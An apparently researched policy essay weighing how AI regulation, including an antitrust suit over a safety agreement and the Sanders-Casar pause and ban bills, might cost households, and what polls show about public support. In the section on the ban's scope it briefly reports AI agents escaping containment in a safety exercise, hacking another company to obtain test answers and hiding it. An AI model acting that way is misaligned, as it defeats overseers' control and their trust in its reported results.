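Suppose competition would have made a $20 monthly plan 50 per cent more valuable over the next year, but under an agreement it becomes only 40 per cent more valuable. If a fair price is proportional to value, the slower product should cost 20 × 1.4 ÷ 1.5, or about $18.67, so a subscriber would be overpaying by about $1.33 a month. American antitrust law allows plaintiffs to recover three times their loss, so the subscriber could claim about $4 for each month with a gap that large.

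An overcharge of $1.33 would be more than 60 times the two cents a month estimated earlier for compliance paperwork. The subscriber would still hardly notice it, because her bill would be the same and her chatbot would be 40 per cent better than the year before. Even the plaintiffs concede, by Levine's account, that the alleged agreement has not yet affected any product, because models take months to develop. They argue that the companies' incentives have already changed, and ask for an injunction as well as damages.

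The plaintiffs don't oppose AI regulation. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to the companies seeking it from Congress, the White House or any other agency, or even seeking an exemption from antitrust law. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. The complaint also doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

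The lawsuit is therefore poor evidence of a coming revolt against AI laws. One of its arguments is that no government agency ordered the slowdown, and that argument would no longer apply if a law required one. A company that delays a model to comply with a statute has not made a deal with its competitors. The suit could strengthen the case for legislation if companies that want to slow down find they can't safely agree to do so without a law.

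The suit also isn't evidence that many subscribers are angry. A class action needs only a few named plaintiffs, and the millions of other people in the proposed class don't have to do anything or even know about it. Lawyers have a strong reason to bring a case whether or not the public cares, because such a large class could win triple damages.

No court has yet ruled on the claims. By 3 October the plaintiffs had served papers on all four companies, none of which had responded, and the court had not approved a class. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is scheduled for 23 December.

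### Benefits nobody sees

Delays may deprive users of a great deal even if they never complain. Critics of AI regulation make this point using opportunity cost, the value of whatever people give up when they choose one course over another. The idea that people overlook such costs goes back at least to the French economist Frédéric Bastiat's 1850 essay *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*.

According to this argument, an AI rule in the short run uses up staff and money that could have gone into something else, and output falls while companies wait. In the long run, some products never appear because the rule made them too slow or risky to develop. The long-run loss could be much larger, since AI is useful in so many industries. A rule that held back a general-purpose model might also hold back the drugs, factory robots or tutoring programs that other people would have built with it.

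Delaying a new model can cause users a large loss that never appears on a bill. Suppose the model would be worth an extra $5 a month to each of 50 million subscribers, and a rule delays it by six weeks. Each subscriber would miss out on about $7 of benefit, or about $350 million in total. The loss from that single delay would be three and a half times the $100 million a year that two large companies might spend on compliance.

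The argument is sound economics, but it doesn't settle whether a rule is worth having. A prevented disaster is as invisible as a product that nobody built, so by the same reasoning, people shouldn't overlook the benefits of regulation. Users lose only six weeks of use when a product is delayed by six weeks, but they may never get it if a rule makes it unprofitable. Critics worry especially about rules that would require approval whenever somebody alters a model or uses it for a new task. The frontier laws in California, New York and the EU don't require that, so the argument applies more strongly to a strict licensing system.

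It is also a claim about how much people lose, and doesn't imply that they will be angry. If anything, it implies that they won't be. Bastiat argued that people fail to notice this kind of loss, and they won't protest against what they don't notice. A critic who thinks AI rules are doing enormous damage can consistently expect the public to stay quiet, and may see that silence as the reason legislators go too far. By the same reasoning, a supporter of the rules can't treat the lack of protest as proof that the losses are small.

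Delays that usually go unnoticed can become visible when the people waiting know exactly what they need. In October 1988, more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental treatments. Many of them were dying, and they knew which drugs they wanted and which agency was delaying them. The agency did speed up access for people with life-threatening illnesses. Someone waiting a month for a better chatbot has far less reason to protest, but patients might protest if regulators kept out a medical AI system that was already saving lives in another country.

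## How would a pause or a ban on frontier AI reach households?

Paperwork that adds two cents a month to a subscription will not anger anyone, but some members of Congress want measures that would cost far more. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill to stop data centre construction. In September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the September bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

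The two bills contain three measures that would affect households very differently: a halt to training more capable models, a ban on systems with certain dangerous abilities, and a freeze on new data centres.

### The first day

The training halt would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). A training run of that size costs about $14 million at the chip prices used earlier for California's threshold, so the halt would reach well beyond the richest companies. It would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before any public release (Roll Call, *AI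 ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

Nobody knows how long it would take to staff a department. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites as a precedent the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause of at least six months. But after Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau took a year to open and another year and a half to issue its main mortgage rules. At a similar pace, a halt would last about two and a half years.

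Users would notice little on the first day of a training halt, and probably for some months afterwards, just as they noticed little when OpenAI and Anthropic paused voluntarily.

The data-centre bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop construction until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. It would also cover upgrades, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. Chatbot users wouldn't notice this on the first day either, but construction workers would. One project employs roughly 500 well-paid construction workers for two to six years, according to the newsletter Gradient Flow.

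Only the ban on dangerous abilities could switch off something people use.

| Measure | What a user would notice on the first day | What could follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt to training | Nothing | No better models, and gradually outdated ones |
| Ban on systems with listed abilities | Possibly the loss of every leading chatbot | Weaker products, or a switch to foreign ones |
| Freeze on data centres | Nothing, except at building sites | Tighter usage limits and higher prices |

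### Would the ban catch today's chatbots?

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, argues that Sanders' bill would outlaw existing AI systems. The bill bans superintelligence and any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six of these traits, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them.

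Roll Call reports that the list includes "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. It also includes the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify one's own functions.

Today's leading models appear to have several of these traits. According to the sponsors' press release, cited by Reason, current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. In November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due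 to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. As for deception, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they had done.

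Casar is right that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but this doesn't answer Reason's objection, because the pause and the ban on precursor traits are separate provisions. A small model that falls outside the pause could still be illegal if it can deceive people.

A better defence is that the sponsors seem to have wanted companies to repair dangerous systems. Sanders and Casar wrote in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from early September, that the new agency would supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. They also seem to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. The summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which arguably includes chatbots already on sale. According to Stan, the bill covers only systems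 that outperform humans at most tasks.

Taken literally, then, the text would outlaw the best current models, but regulators would probably enforce it more loosely. They might let a company keep its chatbot online if it removed the banned abilities. The chatbot could easily keep writing recipes and cover letters, but it might lose the ability to help with programming, since a model that writes excellent software also speeds up AI research. The executives deciding what to remove would be very cautious because, according to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

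The word "possess" could also make the law apply to people at home. Someone who has downloaded a capable open-weight model possesses it, and it would be strange for a government to ask a hobbyist to delete it.

Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Such a law could regulate work inside a few laboratories without restricting chatbots. Its effect would depend on how it defined self-improvement, a term the September bill uses once without defining.

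People were arguing over the bill's scope before anyone had the full text. On the day Sanders announced it, the commentator Andrew Curran posted that it would pause all AI development in the United States. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, shows that post with 309,000 views and one of Sanders' own, which called for a pause on "advanced" AI, with 111,000. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, supports creating an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. If a critic this sympathetic thinks the proposal goes too far, its opponents should have little trouble describing it as a ban on ChatGPT.

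### How much would users lose?

In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimate the consumer surplus from generative AI, which is the difference between what it is worth to users and what they pay for it. Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so sales figures leave out nearly all of this value.

In one study, Americans chose between keeping generative AI for the next month and giving it up for money. Somebody who refuses $50 but accepts $100 values the month of access at between $50 and $100. Varying the offer showed that users would need an average of $98 to go without it for a month. With about 82 million adult users in 2024, that comes to 82 million × $98 × 12, or about $97 billion a year.

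Pew's figures for 2026 imply about 132 million adult users. If each still valued AI at $98 a month, a ban that shut down every chatbot would cost them about $13 billion a month in total. Each user would lose roughly eight times what the French diesel tax rise would have cost a driver who filled up every week. The ban would also take away something that nearly half of all adults already had, all at once, through a law whose sponsors were publicly named. Users might get around it with a VPN and a foreign chatbot, but a literal ban on possession would make even that risky. Of all the measures discussed so far, shutting down every chatbot is the most likely to set off a mass backlash.

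The $98 figure probably overstates how upset a typical user would be. It is an average, and a few people who depend on AI for their work can raise it sharply. Asking people what they would accept to give something up also produces higher answers than asking what they would pay to get it, as loss aversion suggests.

Another problem with applying the figure to a ban is that Collis and Brynjolfsson asked how much one person would have to be paid to stop while everyone else carried on. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), a study of American students by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, found that the average student wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if other students stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for everybody at the university to give it up together. Chatbots are less social than TikTok, so the difference should be smaller. But some people use AI mainly because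 their classmates or rival job applicants do, and they might not mind if everyone had to stop.

On the other hand, the estimate dates from when the models were much worse. It also leaves out most of what businesses gain from AI, and any drugs or other products that people have yet to invent with it.

A training halt would leave the $98 unchanged, and users would lose only the improvements they would otherwise have received. If each year of progress made AI 30 per cent more valuable, a two-year halt would leave users with a product worth $98 a month instead of about $166. The $68 gap is large, but like other forgone improvements it would be hard to notice unless foreign companies kept improving their models and Americans could see the results.

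### Retirement savings

A training halt could still hurt households quickly through the stock market, because share prices reflect what investors expect. Many of the most valuable American companies make AI chips, rent out computing or develop models. In autumn 2025, Michael Cembalest of the bank JPMorgan found that 30 companies closely tied to AI made up about 44 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Anthropic's November disclosure came in an S-1, which a company files before selling shares to the public, so ordinary funds may soon hold more AI shares.

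The measures would affect these companies differently. A developer that had to stop training would save a lot of money, and its profits might even rise for a while, but chipmakers and data centre builders would lose sales immediately.

In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, 58 per cent of American families held shares in some form, mostly through retirement accounts and funds, and 21 per cent held them directly. But the richest tenth of households own nearly nine tenths of all the shares that households hold.

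If AI shares make up 40 per cent of an index fund and a new rule makes them fall by 30 per cent, the fund falls by 12 per cent (0.4 × 30), assuming other shares don't move. The table applies this to two retirement accounts, each with 70 per cent in such a fund and the rest in bonds. The smaller account holds $87,000, the median in 2022 among families with a retirement account.

| | Median account | Wealthy household's account |
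| --- | --- | --- |
| Total savings | $87,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Amount in shares | $60,900 | $1,050,000 |
| Loss | About $7,300 | $126,000 |
| Loss as a share of the account | 8.4% | 8.4% |

A loss of $7,300 is far more than any chatbot user would pay for compliance. But 46 per cent of families had no retirement account. The median family, counting those without accounts, had only a few thousand dollars in one, so it would lose a few hundred dollars at most. People with a traditional pension, which promises a fixed income, would lose nothing directly, because the employer has to make up any shortfall.

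The loss is also only on paper until the saver needs the money. A 35-year-old may never open the statement, but someone planning to retire next year would be badly affected. Savers didn't protest in the streets in 2022, when American shares fell by about 18 per cent, much more than in this example.

Families that own no shares could still suffer if the economy slowed. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, though it was only about 4 per cent of the economy. The true contribution was smaller, because the United States imports much of the equipment and because, without the AI boom, lower interest rates would have encouraged other investment. The boom has continued, and Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the latest upward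 revision partly to business spending on AI. A freeze on data centres would cut that spending most directly.

People also spend less when their shares fall. In *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated that each dollar of lost share wealth reduces spending by about 3.2 cents a year. If American households lost $6 trillion, they would spend about $190 billion less a year, or roughly 0.6 per cent of the economy. Some people would lose their jobs, but there would not necessarily be a recession.

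Debt could make the effects of a pause or ban worse. In November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was increasing risks in the global financial system. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If a rule stopped the AI company from training, the chipmaker could lose a customer and an investment, and the lenders to both companies might cut back on other loans.

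### Would savers blame the rule?

The April 2025 tariffs are a useful precedent because share prices fell by almost exactly as much as in the example. President Trump announced sweeping import taxes on 2 April, and the S&P 500 dropped by about 12 per cent in four trading days. Hardly anyone doubted that the tariffs were the cause. On 9 April he suspended most of them for 90 days, mainly because of trouble in the bond market. Savers had not had time to form a movement, so investors may force a government to retreat without a mass backlash.

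An AI law would probably be harder to blame for a fall in stock prices than tariffs are. A president can announce tariffs in an afternoon, but Congress takes months to pass a bill, and traders would sell a little each time its chances improved. Most of the fall might happen before the final vote. An emergency order to halt training would be much easier to connect with a crash.

AI shares could also fall without any new rule. The Bank of England said that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls, and depended on AI delivering the profits that investors expect. If profits disappoint and shares crash during a debate over a pause, economists will argue for years about whether the profits or the proposed pause caused the crash. AI companies would have reason to blame the proposed pause, and its sponsors would have reason to blame a bubble. Savers would probably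 believe the politicians they already trusted, which would make an organised, cross-party revolt less likely.

### Bills, jobs and data centres

Many people already blame AI itself for everyday costs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026 for *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Only 14 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs. Among people with jobs, 41 per cent were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. About two thirds of all respondents, and 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

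The evidence on electricity bills is mixed and varies by place. The clearest case of data centres raising bills comes from PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. Its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculated that data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for 2025–26. If homes pay 40 per cent of that, it comes to about $12 a month for a household of two or three people. That is hundreds of times the two cents for AI compliance, and close to what the French diesel tax rise would have cost a regular driver.

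But more demand doesn't always raise prices. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states where electricity use had grown faster tended to have smaller price rises between 2019 and 2024. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so each customer pays less of it when there are more customers. This lowers prices only while the grid has spare capacity. Once a utility has to build new plants and power lines, the effect on household bills depends on whether the data centres or everybody else pays for them.

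Voters act before economists settle the question. In November 2025, after repeated increases in their bills, Georgians voted two Republicans off the commission that regulates electricity prices, both by wide margins. Data centres were a big issue in the campaign, although overspending on a nuclear plant had caused much of the increase. The result fits Arnold's account of traceability well. People felt the cost every month and could vote against the officials who had approved it, even if they were partly wrong about where it came from.

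Local opposition to data centres is widespread. In the Annenberg survey, 49 per cent opposed new ones in their area, including 31 per cent who strongly opposed them, while 21 per cent were in favour. Gradient Flow puts opposition closer to 70 per cent. The figures may be compatible, since 70 per cent of Annenberg's respondents were opposed if the 30 per cent who were neutral are excluded. The research project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025.

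Wilson's table explains why these campaigns form so easily. People who live beside a data centre bear a concentrated cost in noise, building work and a changed landscape, so they have good reason to organise, and they can do so at local zoning meetings. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, a driver at 70 miles an hour takes one minute and 42 seconds to pass one complex. The people who benefit are mostly chatbot users far away, and none of them will attend a meeting to defend a particular building.

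Some communities have a lot to gain from data centers. Gradient Flow reports that Microsoft was expected to pay about $19.6 million in property tax for 2026 in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, a village of around 28,000 people, or about $700 per resident. But people there remember that the manufacturer Foxconn promised 13,000 jobs and created about 1,000. When companies offer to pay for grid upgrades or keep household bills down, many residents don't believe them, and a bigger offer can look like a bribe.

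All this makes a freeze on data centres the easiest of the three measures to sell. It would take nothing familiar away from most voters and could relieve them of a cost they already resent. It also attracts people who agree on little else. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both oppose data centres. A training halt could also appeal to workers who fear that the next model will replace them. The appeal has limits, because 57 per cent of Annenberg's respondents expect AI to help medical research, and opponents of a halt would surely talk about delayed cures. Casar seems aware of this, since he spoke of "medical breakthroughs" when he introduced the bill.

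The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, claims in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* that a freeze would limit internet capacity, eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs and raise costs for families. The group has an interest in opposing a freeze, but part of its claim is plausible. If demand for AI kept growing while computing capacity didn't, companies would ration it, most likely by charging more and giving free users fewer messages. Gradient Flow expects banks and governments to outbid small businesses and individuals for the best systems. Users would notice the tighter limits, but few would connect them with a construction ban passed a year or two earlier.

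Supporters of a freeze might be disappointed too. Existing data centres would keep using electricity, and utilities would still have to pay for the power lines they had already built. A freeze could prevent some future increases in electricity bills, but a family that expected its bill to fall would probably see no change.

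## Do people still support AI rules when told what they cost?

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want the government to regulate AI. Respondents give up nothing by answering this way, so some pollsters ask a trade-off question, which names a drawback of the policy before asking for support. That drawback is nearly always slower AI development.

In 2025, Gallup asked adults whether the government's priority should be to keep its rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. It ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to keep its technological lead. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent chose the rules, 9 per cent chose speed and 11 per cent were unsure. Among Republicans, 79 per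 cent chose the rules.

The wording probably raised support for the rules a little. Gallup asked about keeping rules, which sounds safer than adding new ones. It also combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried only about stolen passwords could have chosen the rules.

In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about something closer to a frontier AI law. Eighty-six per cent of adults supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. On a question that mentioned no drawback, 91 per cent said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 7 per cent said it wasn't. The two questions differ in other ways, but the mention of slower development doesn't seem to have put many people off.

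### Is slower AI a cost?

A trade-off question tests people's support for AI rules only if they dislike the cost, and when the cost is slower AI development, most Americans seem to want it anyway. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 54 per cent of Republicans, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27 per cent thought the pace was about right. About eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

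Other polls have found similar results. In a poll reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. TechRadar gives a figure of 71 per cent from a YouGov poll for the Economist.

Quinnipiac also asked how fast American AI companies should move, giving four options. Thirty per cent said they should stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent said they should slow down. The other 23 per cent chose one of the remaining two options or gave no answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

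For most respondents, "even if it slows down AI" is hardly a cost, because they want AI to slow down.

The more informative answers come from people who don't want AI to slow down. Comparing the Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls gives a rough minimum for how many of them back independent standards. Even if all of the 64 per cent of adults who thought AI was moving too fast were among the 86 per cent who backed standards, the other 22 points would have to come from the remaining 36 per cent of adults. So at least about six in ten of the people who didn't think AI was moving too fast must have backed standards that might slow it. The two polls used different samples, so this is only an approximation.

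People who use AI a lot would lose the most if a rule made chatbots worse, but they don't seem opposed to regulation to begin with. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. Among those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 63 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate it, and 6 per cent said it had done too much. Among people who hadn't used AI at all, the figures were 71 and 13 per cent. The question didn't mention any cost of regulation.

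### Safety against innovation

In an ordinary poll, people can say they want both safety and innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made respondents choose by using a conjoint experiment, a method market researchers use to learn which product features matter most to buyers. Each person compares invented packages whose features vary at random, and their choices show how much each feature matters.

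The four-step experiment took place in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

1. Respondents read a short introduction to the benefits and risks of AI in one area, either the workplace, policing or warfare.
2. They saw two proposals for regulating AI in that area. Each proposal had three attributes: its purpose (to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen innovation), who would develop it (governments or technology firms), and whether it would apply nationally or internationally. A computer set the attributes at random.
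3. They picked the proposal they preferred and rated both on a scale from 1 to 7.
4. They compared three pairs in each of the three areas, which makes nine pairs per person and 256,302 proposals in all.

The computer set the attributes at random, so safety proposals and innovation proposals were alike on average in every way except their purpose. Any difference in how often people chose them must therefore have come from that purpose. People chose safety proposals about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent. This 12-point gap was about four times as large as the preference for governments over firms, or for international rules over national ones.

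The gap understates how often safety won when the two purposes competed directly. In about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so it couldn't affect the choice. If safety won a share *q* of the other 57 per cent, then

gap = 0.57 × (*q* − (1 − *q*))

The exact gap was 12.5 points, which makes *q* about 61 per cent. The table applies the same formula to each country, assuming that the share of matching pairs was the same everywhere.

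| Country | Gap in favour of safety (points) | Share won by safety in a direct contest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 22 | 70% |
| Germany | 21 | 68% |
| United States | 17 | 65% |
| South Africa | 14 | 62% |
| Brazil | 9 | 58% |
| India | 3 | 53% |
| China | 1 | 51% |

The gaps in India and China are small enough to be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people there may care more about growth driven by technology.

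Even in the United States, the 65 to 35 split is much closer than the 80 to 9 that Gallup found. Careless answers explain some of the difference. About 39 per cent of respondents failed a rather demanding attention check, and people picked whichever proposal came first 56 per cent of the time. The options also differed from Gallup's. Both proposals in the experiment were regulations, so respondents could choose innovation without giving up rules, and they also had two other attributes to weigh.

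The preference was also mild. Changing a proposal's purpose from innovation to safety raised its average rating by about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. People with such a mild preference may not do much to defend a safety law if it becomes expensive.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The gap in favour of safety was 8.5 points smaller among the elite. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. If the difference is real, legislators who talk mostly to well-paid professionals may underestimate how much other voters want safety rules.

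### Hearing the other side

People might support AI rules only because they haven't heard the arguments against them. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a University of Maryland survey designed to address this possibility. Between 30 July and 7 August 2025, researchers gave 1,202 adults a briefing on several proposals, then arguments for and against, before asking for a decision. Experts from each side of the debate had checked that the briefings were fair and the arguments were the strongest available.

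Some of the proposals concerned AI that makes important decisions about people, for example in hiring or healthcare. Between 59 and 69 per cent of respondents found the arguments against regulating it convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77 and 84 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 79 per cent wanted such programs to pass a government test before use, and 78 per cent wanted the government to be able to audit programs already in use. In 2024, the figures were 81 and 77 per cent.

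Many people must have found an argument against the rules convincing and supported the rules anyway. If 59 per cent found the argument convincing and 79 per cent favoured testing, at least 38 per cent did both (59 + 79 − 100). So telling people that regulation has a cost doesn't necessarily turn them against it.

The Maryland survey is the best evidence that people can still support AI rules after hearing the arguments against them. Everyone in the survey read both sides at equal length, but in a real debate, a well-funded campaign might reach voters many times before they heard any reply. Respondents were also considering tests of software used in hiring and healthcare, which could affect them personally in a way that a report on bioweapons risks wouldn't.

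### When the cost is a sum of money

None of these surveys includes a dollar amount or a product that people would lose, and no prominent AI poll seems to. Nobody knows how many of the 86 per cent who supported independent standards in Quinnipiac's poll would still do so if the standards added $2 or $20 to a monthly subscription. The closest evidence on losing a product is Ipsos's British polling, in which support for keeping under-16s off social media fell if the law also banned VPNs.

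Climate pollsters have asked about the cost to households for years. In November 2018, AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy policy institute asked Americans whether they would support a monthly fee on their electricity bills to combat climate change. Support fell from 57 per cent for a $1 fee to 28 per cent for a $10 fee, which 68 per cent opposed.

Researchers can also include the cost in a conjoint experiment. In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve listed a monthly household cost among the features of hypothetical climate treaties. People in France, Germany, Britain and the United States were less willing to support treaties that cost more.

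Support can also fall during a real campaign. In June 2021 Swiss voters rejected a climate law that would have allowed higher charges on petrol and a new tax on flights. A poll for the national broadcaster had found 60 per cent in favour in early May, and a later one found 54 per cent, but only 48.4 per cent voted yes. Opponents had campaigned heavily on what the law would cost families. Their campaign was probably not the only reason for the defeat, because two proposals to restrict pesticides on the same ballot brought out many rural voters who disliked all three measures.

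Support for AI rules would probably fall less steeply than support for an electricity fee. Nearly every household pays for electricity, but most adults don't pay for a chatbot, so a $10 rise in the price of a subscription would cost them nothing directly. The estimated cost of today's paperwork, two cents a month, is also far below the smallest fee in the climate poll. But only 57 per cent supported a $1 fee, so some people may object to paying anything.

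A pollster could test this fairly cheaply by dividing 4,000 adults at random into four equal groups and asking them all whether they support the same safety standard. One group would hear nothing about price, and the other three would hear that the standard would add $2, $10 or $20, respectively, to a monthly subscription. With 1,000 people in each group, a five-point difference in support between any two groups would be unlikely to be due to chance. A fifth group could hear that the standard would remove a feature they use.

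### Hypothetical answers and leading questions

Even a question about money would only measure what people say they would pay. In *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies that compared such answers with real payments. The median ratio of stated to real payments was 1.35, so people who said they would pay $13.50 typically paid about $10. Polls that name a cost may therefore overstate how much people would accept.

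The choice of alternatives can matter even more. When the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 about banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, the result depended almost entirely on the other options offered.

| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

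The share of voters who chose a ban was 63 per cent or 21 per cent, depending on the alternative they were offered, so a campaigner could truthfully cite either figure to a legislator. Similarly, 57 per cent chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, but 38 per cent did when the alternative came with safeguards. Many people who choose a ban in a poll seem to be rejecting the lack of rules, and would probably accept something milder.

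Support for federal oversight held up better, ranging from 59 to 78 per cent across eight wordings, and the opposing answer never got more than 24 per cent. The institute's most striking figure, that 86 per cent want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, is less informative. Respondents only had to agree or disagree with a statement that didn't mention any cost, and people tend to agree with statements in surveys.

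Some of the organisations that pay for these polls want stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. That is about twice the 30 per cent who told Quinnipiac that companies should stop. Much of the difference is probably because Quinnipiac also let people choose a slowdown, while the institute asked only about a pause. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults for the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, found that 76 per cent said companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. The question didn't mention how much this might cost or how long it might take.

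But polls by organizations other than the campaigners also found a majority. The Special Competitive Studies Project would, if anything, have preferred Americans to be keener on speed, and Fox News has no obvious reason to exaggerate support for regulation. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters in the Fox News poll preferred a careful approach, even when the alternative was staying ahead of countries like China.

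Voters who support AI safety standards could still be angry about a particular law if they thought officials had botched it. According to Fox News, 63 per cent of voters lack confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

### How much do people care?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI ranked low among the problems people considered important in June 2025, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The survey covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The researchers want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, so they had no reason to play down public interest in AI. They also tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children were the most likely to move them to act, while the risk of human extinction was the least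 likely.

AI has probably become more important to voters since then. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres featured in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections, and 74 per cent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue.

When few people care much about an issue, neither supporters nor opponents of a rule can easily bring out a crowd. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that organised interests and officials mostly decide policy in such cases.

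People who haven't thought much about an issue may also change their minds once it affects them. The Annenberg centre interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer of 2026. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64 for the effect they expected AI to have on the country and 0.55 for whether they wanted data centres nearby. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, so answers shifted a fair amount, although some of that was probably careless answering.

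Over those four months, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about two thirds, but opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by about 12 points, to 61 per cent. Opinion shifted quickly on something that might be built nearby, so it could also shift quickly on AI rules if they began to cost households something.

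## Does the fear of losing to China turn the public against regulation?

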